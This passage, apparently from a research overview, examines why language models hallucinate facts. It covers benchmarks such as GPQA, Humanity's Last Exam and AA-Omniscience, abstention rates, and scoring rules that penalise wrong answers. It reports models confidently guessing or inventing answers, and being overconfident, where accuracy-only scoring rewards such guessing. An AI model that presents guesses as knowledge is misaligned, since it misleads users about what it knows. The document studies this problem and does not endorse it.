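The evidence for missing facts and for failed recall mostly concerns different kinds of fact. Kalai and colleagues' proof covers facts that never appeared in the training text. WikiProfile takes all its facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to use in training, and even its least viewed pages cover subjects prominent enough to have an article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources. A 95% encoding rate on Wikipedia facts is weak evidence that a model has stored a birthday that appeared once in a local obituary.

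The boundary between having a fact and not having it is also not sharp. A model may have learned a fact so weakly that it can produce the fact only after reading most of the original paragraph. WikiProfile would call this a recall failure, but seeing the fact more often in training might fix it just as well as better reasoning would. Storage also falls from 2 bits to 1 bit per parameter when models see facts less often, which suggests that rare facts can be only partly learned.

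The strongest models' errors on rare facts that Wikipedia covers probably come mainly from failing to recall facts they have stored. Failure to store the fact at all already explains many errors in small models, and it should become a more important cause as questions move to facts that only a few texts state.

A test with increasingly deep questions could show where the main cause of errors changes from failed recall to facts that were never stored. If the model has stored a fact but can't recall it, reasoning, multiple-choice options and surrounding text should all help, and reversed questions should be harder than direct ones. If the fact was never stored, these aids should do little more than improve the model's guesses, but a document containing the answer should still help. The benefit of reasoning should therefore grow at first, as deeper questions make direct recall worse, and then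 shrink as fewer of the answers are stored at all.

Li's results have roughly this shape, with the largest gains in the middle tiers and none in the last. They are only weak support, because many correct answers in tier 7 are probably guesses. WikiProfile's encoding test would be more informative for such questions, but a tester would first have to find, for each fact, a text that contains it and that the model probably saw in training. Such a text may not exist for the rarest facts.

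## When models guess and when they say they do not know

A model that never stored a fact, or can't retrieve it, can still avoid a wrong answer by responding "I don't know." Wrong answers therefore don't have to become more common as questions get deeper and accuracy falls. In the hardest tier of Li's test, for example, Claude Fable 5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5 Pro at similar accuracy.

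The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly equals the share it attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts. If a model attempts 80% of head questions and gets 20% of those wrong, it answers 16% of all head questions wrongly. If it attempts 40% of tail questions and gets 40% of those wrong, it also answers 16% of all tail questions wrongly, although its accuracy across all questions drops from 64% on head questions to 24% on tail questions.

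Bang and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they abstain. The table shows results for four models from 2024 on 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia pages. The share of wrong answers is calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 27% |
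| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1% | 17.9% | 52.0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 40.1% | 20.0% | 50% |

The last two models are the same size, but Llama 3.3 attempted many more questions. It got about 10 points more right and 22 points more wrong, so roughly 70% of the additional answers were wrong.

Most of the models abstained more often on obscure pages. GPT-4o rarely abstained at any level of obscurity, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose on the most obscure pages. For Llama 3.1 405B, that share stayed fairly constant, and its accuracy fell on more obscure pages mainly because it abstained more.

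### Obscure subjects and invented ones

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared questions about obscure things with questions about things that don't exist. Their benchmark mostly tests long answers with citations, but they added 350 short questions for this experiment. Of these, 100 were about artworks and 100 about research papers. For each subject, half the questions were about real but obscure items and half about invented ones, and both halves used the same templates. The real artworks came from local galleries and lesser-known artists, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, don't separate obscure facts from invented ones.

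One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented one. For both artworks and papers, the models did poorly on the real items but were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. This is surprising because a specific answer can be right only if the item is real.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure real titles because these have often left faint traces in the training text. The traces give a model some chance of guessing correctly, and its training has rewarded correct guesses. An invented title has no consistent presence in the training text, so the model can detect that it has no information about it.

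The results fit this hypothesis, but the experiment didn't measure the traces, since nobody counted how often the titles appear in the models' training text. The models may also recognize invented titles by their style. The questions ask for details that few texts give, such as an artwork's dimensions or a paper's identification number. A model might have learned a lot about an artist but nothing about the size of a particular work, so the rarity of the detail may matter as much as the obscurity of the subject. With 50 questions in each group, a percentage for one model could be off by as much as 14 points either way.

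GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on the obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. The tendency to guess about obscure subjects therefore depends partly on how developers train and run a model.

### Invented names with familiar parts

Bang and colleagues also asked models about things that don't exist and counted how often they replied as if those things were real. Some questions concerned invented businesses and events in real cities and countries, and the researchers grouped these places by how often books mention them. If knowing a little about a subject makes models more likely to guess, they should accept these inventions most often when books mention the place a moderate number of times, because they know a little about those places.

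The study's main text reports that acceptance was lowest for places of middling frequency, but its appendix reports that it was highest. Both give the same explanation, that models are least sure of the limits of their knowledge about these places and so abstain less. That explanation fits only the appendix's version, which is probably correct. The study's tables can't confirm this because they don't separate the results by place.

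Even if the appendix is right, this only weakly supports the hypothesis. The traces concern the city, not the invented business, and knowing a lot about London doesn't help a model rule out a small bookstore there.

The tables are more useful for comparing two ways of inventing names. The researchers made one set by recombining parts of real names of medicines, animals, plants and bacteria, producing names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. Language models made up the other set, which names businesses, events and products. All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often, although a passage in the study describes the opposite pattern. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the others, and Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11% and 2%.

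The higher acceptance of names with real parts fits the idea of faint traces, but the two sets also cover different kinds of things. Even among the recombined names, GPT-4o accepted 22% of the medicines and 91% of the bacteria. A scientific name also gives a model material for an answer. When asked about the nonexistent *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model took the genus from the question and replied that the species was a flowering plant of the genus *Koponeniella*, native to Mexico.

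### Details that are easy to make up

Models also guess about invented subjects, and how often they do so depends on the detail requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as the country of a landmark or the head of a company. They checked the names against Wikipedia and Wikidata and found only five possible matches among 3,000. Because the right response was to abstain, they counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

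The researchers wanted to know whether models guess more readily when a simple rule connects subjects to answers. A language model represents each name internally as a long list of numbers. For each relation, they used real examples to fit one formula for all subjects:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the subject's list, ô is the predicted list for the answer, W is a table of weights, and b is a fixed adjustment. The relation is more linear if, on examples not used for fitting, ô is much closer in direction to the true answer's list than s is.

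Models gave specific answers more often for more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of specific answers was between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 0.90 in a 24-billion-parameter model, and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. One model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States and the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. The relations in these examples, a hall's country and a star's constellation, are highly linear. Models were more likely to abstain on less linear relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

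Lu and colleagues propose that the general rule leads the model to a plausible country even when it has no information about the building. A simpler explanation is that guessing is easy because there are few countries and constellations to choose from. Their checks suggest that linearity has some effect beyond this, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. Fifteen relations are also too few to rule out other differences between them as explanations.

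When models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. The details that models are best at supplying can therefore also be the ones they most readily make up. A comparison of abstention rates between obscure and invented subjects should ask for the same details about both, as Fan and colleagues did.

### Errors on popular subjects

Some errors happen because a model has a lot of information about a subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears with Chicago, and that association would give the right answer if the question were where he worked as a community organizer. By contrast, a model that names Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston is probably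 not using any information about her.

To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the probabilities of the model's next words changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the probabilities changed more than the average for correct answers. They used 12,293 facts from Wikidata and grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

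| Outcome | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Other error | 94% | 34% |
| All errors | 95% | 48% |

The total number of errors fell by half as subjects became more popular, which supports earlier work linking hallucinations to unpopular subjects. But associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. Cheang and colleagues say that this rise contradicts the earlier work, but the results show that popularity affects different types of error differently.

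The task also differs from ordinary questions because the model had to complete a sentence, so every gap in its knowledge was likely to produce an error, whereas a chatbot could have abstained. Associated errors are much harder to prevent by abstaining. Programs that read the model's internal activity distinguished other errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUC for associated errors was only 0.58 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

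Training the model to abstain had a similar limitation. The researchers trained it on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers. It then declined to answer 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

By a rough calculation, if those rates applied equally at every level of popularity, accuracy after training would be about 37% for the most popular subjects and 4% for the least popular. About 16% of questions on the popular subjects and 18% on the obscure ones would get wrong answers, so counting wrong answers would hide nearly all of the effect of depth. The error rate among answers, however, would be 31% for the popular subjects and 83% for the obscure ones.

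### Common medical terms and rare code numbers

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on phrases from hospital discharge summaries. The models had to supply each phrase's identification number in SNOMED CT, a standard catalog of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the numbers they gave did not exist in the current US edition. How common a concept was had almost no relationship to how often the models invented its number (the correlation was −0.039).

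This result is weak evidence about whether models know more about common subjects. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from training text. Doctors often write abbreviations such as MCV, a measurement of red blood cells, but they don't normally write the SNOMED number beside them, so a common subject can have a rare attribute. Abbreviations for blood tests were among the phrases that most often led to invented numbers.

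The models also had to produce the numbers digit by digit, and each number ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most settings, more than 99% of the badly formed numbers had the wrong check digit. When a model guesses a city or an author, by contrast, its answer will usually at least be a real one.

The measure of error is also narrow, because Born and colleagues count only nonexistent numbers as hallucinations, not real numbers that belong to a different concept. Claude Opus 4.6 got 45% of the marked phrases right and invented numbers for 14%, so about 41% of its answers were real numbers for the wrong concept, and the correlation leaves these errors out. The correlation also appears to use raw frequencies instead of logarithms, which gives a few very common concepts a large influence.

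The researchers found that models invented numbers slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. The models invented almost none when they could choose from a list of candidates. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival coding system, but anyone with the catalog can check whether a number exists. Their findings are good evidence that a familiar subject doesn't guarantee a correct answer. This is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on how often texts mention the subject and the answer together.

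### Whether the wording warns the reader

A model can also answer a question but say that it is unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five open models do this without being asked, using 142 questions in two versions, one complete and one missing the information that identifies the subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

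The models answered 98% of the complete questions. When the subject was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 34% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Correct answers fell from 60% to 32% of all questions and wrong answers from 38.5% to 34.5%, so the share of answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 52%.

Across both versions, models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. But hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56. Wrong guesses about unidentified subjects were not significantly more likely to contain a hedge than other wrong answers.

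The share of answers without a hedge depends on how hedging is defined. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some answers they count as unhedged express mild doubt. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged longer qualifications.

The study also reports an error rate of 57% among answers to specialist questions and 34% among answers to general ones. This is poor evidence about specialist knowledge because the two groups contain different mixes of tests. Of the 64 specialist questions, 34 come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the other 30 are medical and legal questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, asked without the answer options. The general group also contains MMLU questions, on geography. The table shows the error rates among answers to the complete questions,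 excluding the two legal ones.

| Source | Group | Questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General | 59 | 18% |
| MMLU geography | General | 19 | 64% |
| TruthfulQA | Specialist | 34 | 45% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | Specialist | 28 | 58% |

A general subject has the highest error rate. Fourteen of the MMLU questions refer to the missing answer options, as in "Which of the following", and make little sense without them. When the researchers removed those questions, the gap between the groups remained, at 55% against 29%. But most of the remaining general questions were ordinary trivia, so the gap may reflect the choice of tests as much as the need for specialist knowledge.

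### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a test counts only correct answers, an abstention and a wrong answer both score zero, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give this as the second part of their explanation of hallucinations, alongside a minimum error rate for base models. Developers choose models and training methods partly by test scores, which favors guessing. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

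A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Calling this threshold t and solving for L gives the penalty that produces it:

L = t / (1 − t)

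If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A tester can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold as a decimal (0.75 for 75%).

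A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini in accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

If a model correctly judged its chances of being right at every depth and answered only when they were above 75%, fewer than a quarter of its answers in any depth band would be wrong, on average. The share of all questions it got right would still fall as questions got deeper, but abstentions would replace the lost correct answers.

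### Stating the penalty in the question

Asking a model to abstain when unsure doesn't specify how confident it must be to answer, and models don't always follow the request. OpenAI describes asking a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the prompt might specify that a wrong answer loses one point and that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The same model could then decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for errors.

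They tested how such rules affect a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice. If the two answers agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
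| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it. When errors are penalized and the models are told so, the check improves every score. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the check also improved all four scores when the researchers subtracted a point for errors without telling the models.

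Stating the rule helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models did adjust their behavior, but not enough for higher stakes. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

An open rubric therefore measures both what a model knows and how well it judges its own chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions with an open rubric are less realistic than ordinary ones, because users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. Scoring every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention also gives no credit for hedging. "I would guess 1854" gets the same score as "1854", although a reader of the first would know to check the date.

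## What specialist benchmarks show about depth

Most of the tests described so far ask about people, places, films and dates. Specialist content is harder to test because someone without training in the field can't easily write questions or check answers. Experts wrote the questions for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the best-known specialist benchmarks. A language model wrote the questions for a third, AA-Omniscience, from professional sources.

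Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly, but the rise doesn't show how accuracy changes with depth. Each benchmark is designed for a single level of difficulty, and the two that experts wrote test reasoning together with knowledge.

### Questions that outsiders could not look up

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Testers often use a subset called GPQA Diamond. According to the *GPQA Diamond* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool, specialists with PhDs wrote and validated the subset's 198 questions.

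Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that, in tests by GPQA's designers, experts with PhDs answered 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, even with web access. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

If experts choose the intended answer to a GPQA question, the answer key is probably sound, and if outsiders miss it even with a search engine, the question probably requires training in the field. This procedure favors questions that people have to work out from their understanding of a field, rather than questions about rare facts. The date of the Bridge of Oich, for example, is obscure, but anyone with a search engine could find it, so it would not count as "Google-proof".

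GPQA Diamond is no longer difficult for the best models. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 96.3%, missing about seven questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, no longer considers high GPQA scores a strong sign of progress. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, included GPQA Diamond in its combined benchmark index in November 2025 but has since dropped it.

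In Li's comparison, models of a given size improved quickly on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on SimpleQA. GPQA scores therefore seem to depend heavily on reasoning, and a model could score 96% while missing many rarely stated facts that a specialist might need.

### Questions that models had already failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was a response to benchmarks that had become too easy. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026). Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

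The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The questions had to be original, have a short answer that was easy to verify, and resist a simple web search. They then went through three stages:

1. Several leading models tried each question. If they got it right, the organizers rejected it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.
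2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field commented on the questions, and the contributors improved them. This left about 6,000 candidates.
3. Organizers and expert reviewers chose 2,500 questions for the public set. They kept others private to check whether developers were tuning their models to the public ones.

About 41% of the public questions are in mathematics, and 9% are in the humanities and social sciences. The knowledge they require varies widely. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. As with the AA-Omniscience question about arteries in the pelvis, the answer is a small number that few texts state. Another asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two mathematical objects that the question defines. A model could know every relevant definition and still fail to work out the answer.

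The designers also asked each model to state its confidence in its answer, from 0% to 100%. Calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy. If a model were 95% confident in every answer but got only 5% right, its calibration error would be 90%.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 75% |
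| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The designers say accuracy is low partly because they removed questions that models could answer. They attribute part of the remaining accuracy to chance, because a model that fails a question once may guess correctly the next time. Accuracy was also higher on multiple-choice questions, which make up about a quarter of the test. The designers therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

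The selection process may also have exaggerated the models' overconfidence. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. If a tester keeps only the questions it got wrong, the model will look badly overconfident, even though its stated confidence was accurate for the original set. This effect should be weaker for models released after the selection, such as GPT-5, whose calibration error was lower than the others' but still large.

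Reasoning matters on HLE. When the designers grouped replies by length, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the length, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then fell. They conclude that more reasoning isn't always better. But models probably write their longest replies to the questions they find hardest, which could explain the fall even if the extra reasoning helped.

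### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A single HLE score doesn't show whether a model lacked the facts or failed to reason from them. HLE-Diamond, a revised version, splits its 1,000 questions evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its overall index on October 27 and reports a separate score for each half. It says HLE's creators cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities.

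The split could reveal differences that the overall score hides. Two models might both score 50%, one with 50% on each half and the other with 80% on reasoning and 20% on knowledge. The second would be a poor choice for someone who needs a model to recall specialist facts from memory, and giving it documents would probably help it more than it would help the first.

The gap between a model's two scores is harder to interpret, because a model that does better on reasoning may just have had easier questions there. Comparing models avoids this problem, since they all answer the same questions. With 500 questions in each half, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so small differences may be due to chance.

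Images also complicate the comparison, because 272 of the 1,000 questions include one. Models that can't process images receive only the text of these questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on the full set. Such a model could lose up to 27 points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge or reasoning.

HLE-Diamond also doesn't rank its knowledge questions by depth. A low score on that half would show that a model lacked many of the facts, but not whether it failed mainly on obscure subjects, rarely stated details or very precise answers. The score counts only correct answers, so a wrong guess is treated the same as no answer.

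### Writing questions from professional sources

AA-Omniscience comes closer to a pure test of recall. Its original version had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because people already use language models in them and the work depends on precise facts. Together, the fields account for 44% of US wages.

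Jackson and colleagues argue that such knowledge matters even when a model can search the web. Their launch article gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, preferring recent sources. A model working from a document can ask about facts that it could not have recalled. This avoids a problem with Li's seven-tier test, for which GPT-5 rarely managed to write hard questions.

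GPT-5 also revised or removed unsuitable questions. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage, a rule in contract law about which losses a party can recover. Many cases address it, so GPT-5 narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council case. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer concerned the document and not the programming language.

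Jackson and colleagues made the test difficult by trying the questions on models from many developers and using the results to choose the final set. They don't give a cutoff for how many models had to fail. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 may favor related models, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

The questions combine several kinds of depth. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The case is obscure, and the farm's location is a minor detail of it. Another asks in which version of NumPy a particular function first accepted an empty list. NumPy is a popular software library, but this detail about it is rare. The answer must also be precise, because under the grading instructions 1.5.0 is correct and "1.5" is wrong.

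### Penalizing wrong answers

The AA-Omniscience prompt asks models to give just the answer or admit that they don't know it. The main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

Index = 100 × (c − w) / (c + p + w + a)

As before, c, w and a are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The number of partially correct answers is p, and these count toward the total but earn no credit. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores zero.

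With this 1-point penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, so a model may abstain too often or too rarely, depending on how much confidence it requires before answering.

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table shows results for four models. The last three columns are approximate values calculated from the first two, except for the index of 4.8, which is the published figure.

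| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index because it made fewer errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on most questions and had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, the highest share in this table.

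Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as relatively reliable and suggest that models like it may suit systems with search tools. That makes sense if the system searches whenever the model abstains. But someone relying on the model's own answers would be worse off with Haiku than with any of the other three.

The results also show that specialist recall differs from general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' overall index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did much better on AA-Omniscience than its general ability would suggest. Among open models, accuracy rose with size, as it did on Li's test, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall.

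### Results on the harder version

The current version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions. To make it, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published from the original set, then added new questions and corrected some ambiguous or mistaken ones. Most models score lower on the new version than on the old one.

The best scores are nevertheless far higher than when the original test launched. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index, now called the net score, with 54 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, up from a best of 39% a year earlier. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

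The two versions aren't directly comparable, but removing easy questions should have made high scores harder to reach, so the change in questions is unlikely to explain a rise from 4.8 to 54.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached their scores in different ways. The table gives their published results and, where figures are missing, approximate values calculated from the formulas.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
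|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Abstained or partially correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Error rate among answers | about 7% | about 24% |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. About one in four of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. At the launch in 2025, the highest-scoring model got almost half of its answers wrong. Models can now answer difficult specialist questions with a low error rate if they abstain on many of them.

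The ranking of the two models depends on the penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues considered reducing it to half a point, which would leave the two almost tied, at about 57 for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Gemini 4 Carbon. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately and gives accuracy twice the weight.

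Larger models, more relevant training text and better recall through reasoning could all have contributed to the higher accuracy. It doesn't show that models have become better at storing specialist facts for their size. Li found little or no such improvement in open models, and the developers of the leading models don't disclose how large those models are.

Developers might also have trained their models on published test questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When v1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, differing by 0.2 points on average. This shows that the public set is representative, but not whether models will gain an advantage on it once developers have had time to train on it.

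### Differences between fields and within them

The leading model varied by field at the 2025 launch. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in this last field but sixteenth overall.

These rankings help in choosing a model, but they don't show which fields are hardest. Artificial Analysis rescales the scores in its charts separately for each field, from the worst model to the best, so a model can look strong in law and weak in health even if its scores were the same before rescaling. The index also combines accuracy with how readily a model guesses, so a model may lead in a field because it answers more questions correctly or because it abstains when it would have been wrong.

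Even unscaled scores would be hard to compare between fields. Testers chose the questions partly for their difficulty, and nothing ensures that a hard legal question is as obscure as a hard medical one. Scores for single topics are also imprecise because version 1.1 averages only about 71 questions per topic. A score near 50% could be off by about 12 points either way.

AA-Omniscience divides its results by field and topic, and its software questions by programming language, but not by how obscure the subject is. Its score for law therefore doesn't show whether a model fails mainly on obscure cases or also misses important details of famous ones. To measure how accuracy falls with depth within one profession, a tester would have to ask questions of different depths about it. In law, for example, the tester could ask for the same detail about cases that later judgments cite thousands of times,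 a few times or never.

The two studies of single fields described earlier only partly fill this gap. In Li's test, models recognized the most cited computer scientists far more often than the least cited, but the questions were about who did the research, not the technical knowledge that people in the field use. Born and colleagues related how common a medical concept was only to how often models invented its code number, so their result doesn't show how accuracy varies within medicine.

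### What happens when testers remove easy questions

HLE and AA-Omniscience both use models' answers to choose difficult questions. This keeps a test useful for comparing the strongest models, but it makes the scores depend on the selection. For example, CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that each of seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and uses the other 40 in its overall index. If one of those models solved half of the 40 harder problems, it would score 50% on that subset but 71% on the full set.

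Removing questions that a model answers correctly can also make equally knowledgeable models look very different. Take a model that gets 95% right in the head, 70% in the torso and 15% in the tail, with 1,000 questions in each band. If a tester discards every question it answers correctly, 1,200 remain:

| Band | Questions left | Expected correct answers from a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 50 | 47.5 |
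| Torso | 300 | 210 |
| Tail | 850 | 127.5 |
| Total | 1,200 | 385 |

The first model scores zero on the remaining questions if it gives the same answers again. The second model matches the first's accuracy in every band of the original test, but it scores 32% on the remaining questions because the facts it lacks are unrelated to those the first lacks. Neither score shows that both models answer 95% of head questions correctly but only 15% of tail questions.

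Real models tend to miss the same obscure facts, so the difference would usually be smaller. Claude Sonnet 4 came out after HLE's designers had chosen their questions and scored only 7.8%, so merely being a different model gave it little advantage. Some of the later rise on HLE could still come from this effect. Li's test has the opposite bias in tier 6, where the selection favors Gemini 3.1 Pro.

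The remaining questions aren't all deep, either. In the example, 350 of the 1,200 come from the head and torso, and these may remain because of an odd gap in one model's knowledge or bad luck. Using several models to select the questions would remove more of them, but also obscure facts that only one of the models knew.

A test without easy questions also can't show whether models answer them reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people can easily solve. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently on closely related versions of each task, their average fell to 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, so this is weak evidence about factual recall. But it shows that excellent results on specialist tests don't guarantee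 consistent success on simple tasks.

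## Errors of detail in long answers

Specialist benchmarks, like most of the tests described so far, ask for one short answer at a time. People also ask chatbots for biographies, explanations and summaries, and a reply of several paragraphs can contain dozens of factual claims. A single mark for the whole reply wouldn't show which are wrong, so researchers split long answers into separate claims and check each one.

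### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method, FActScore, in 2023. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, give the example of the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The method has three steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. Here they are "He was born on March 9, 1941" and "He was born in Ramos Mejia".
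2. A program finds reference text about the subject. FActScore uses Wikipedia.
3. A judge decides whether the text supports each statement. In this example the date is right and the place is wrong.

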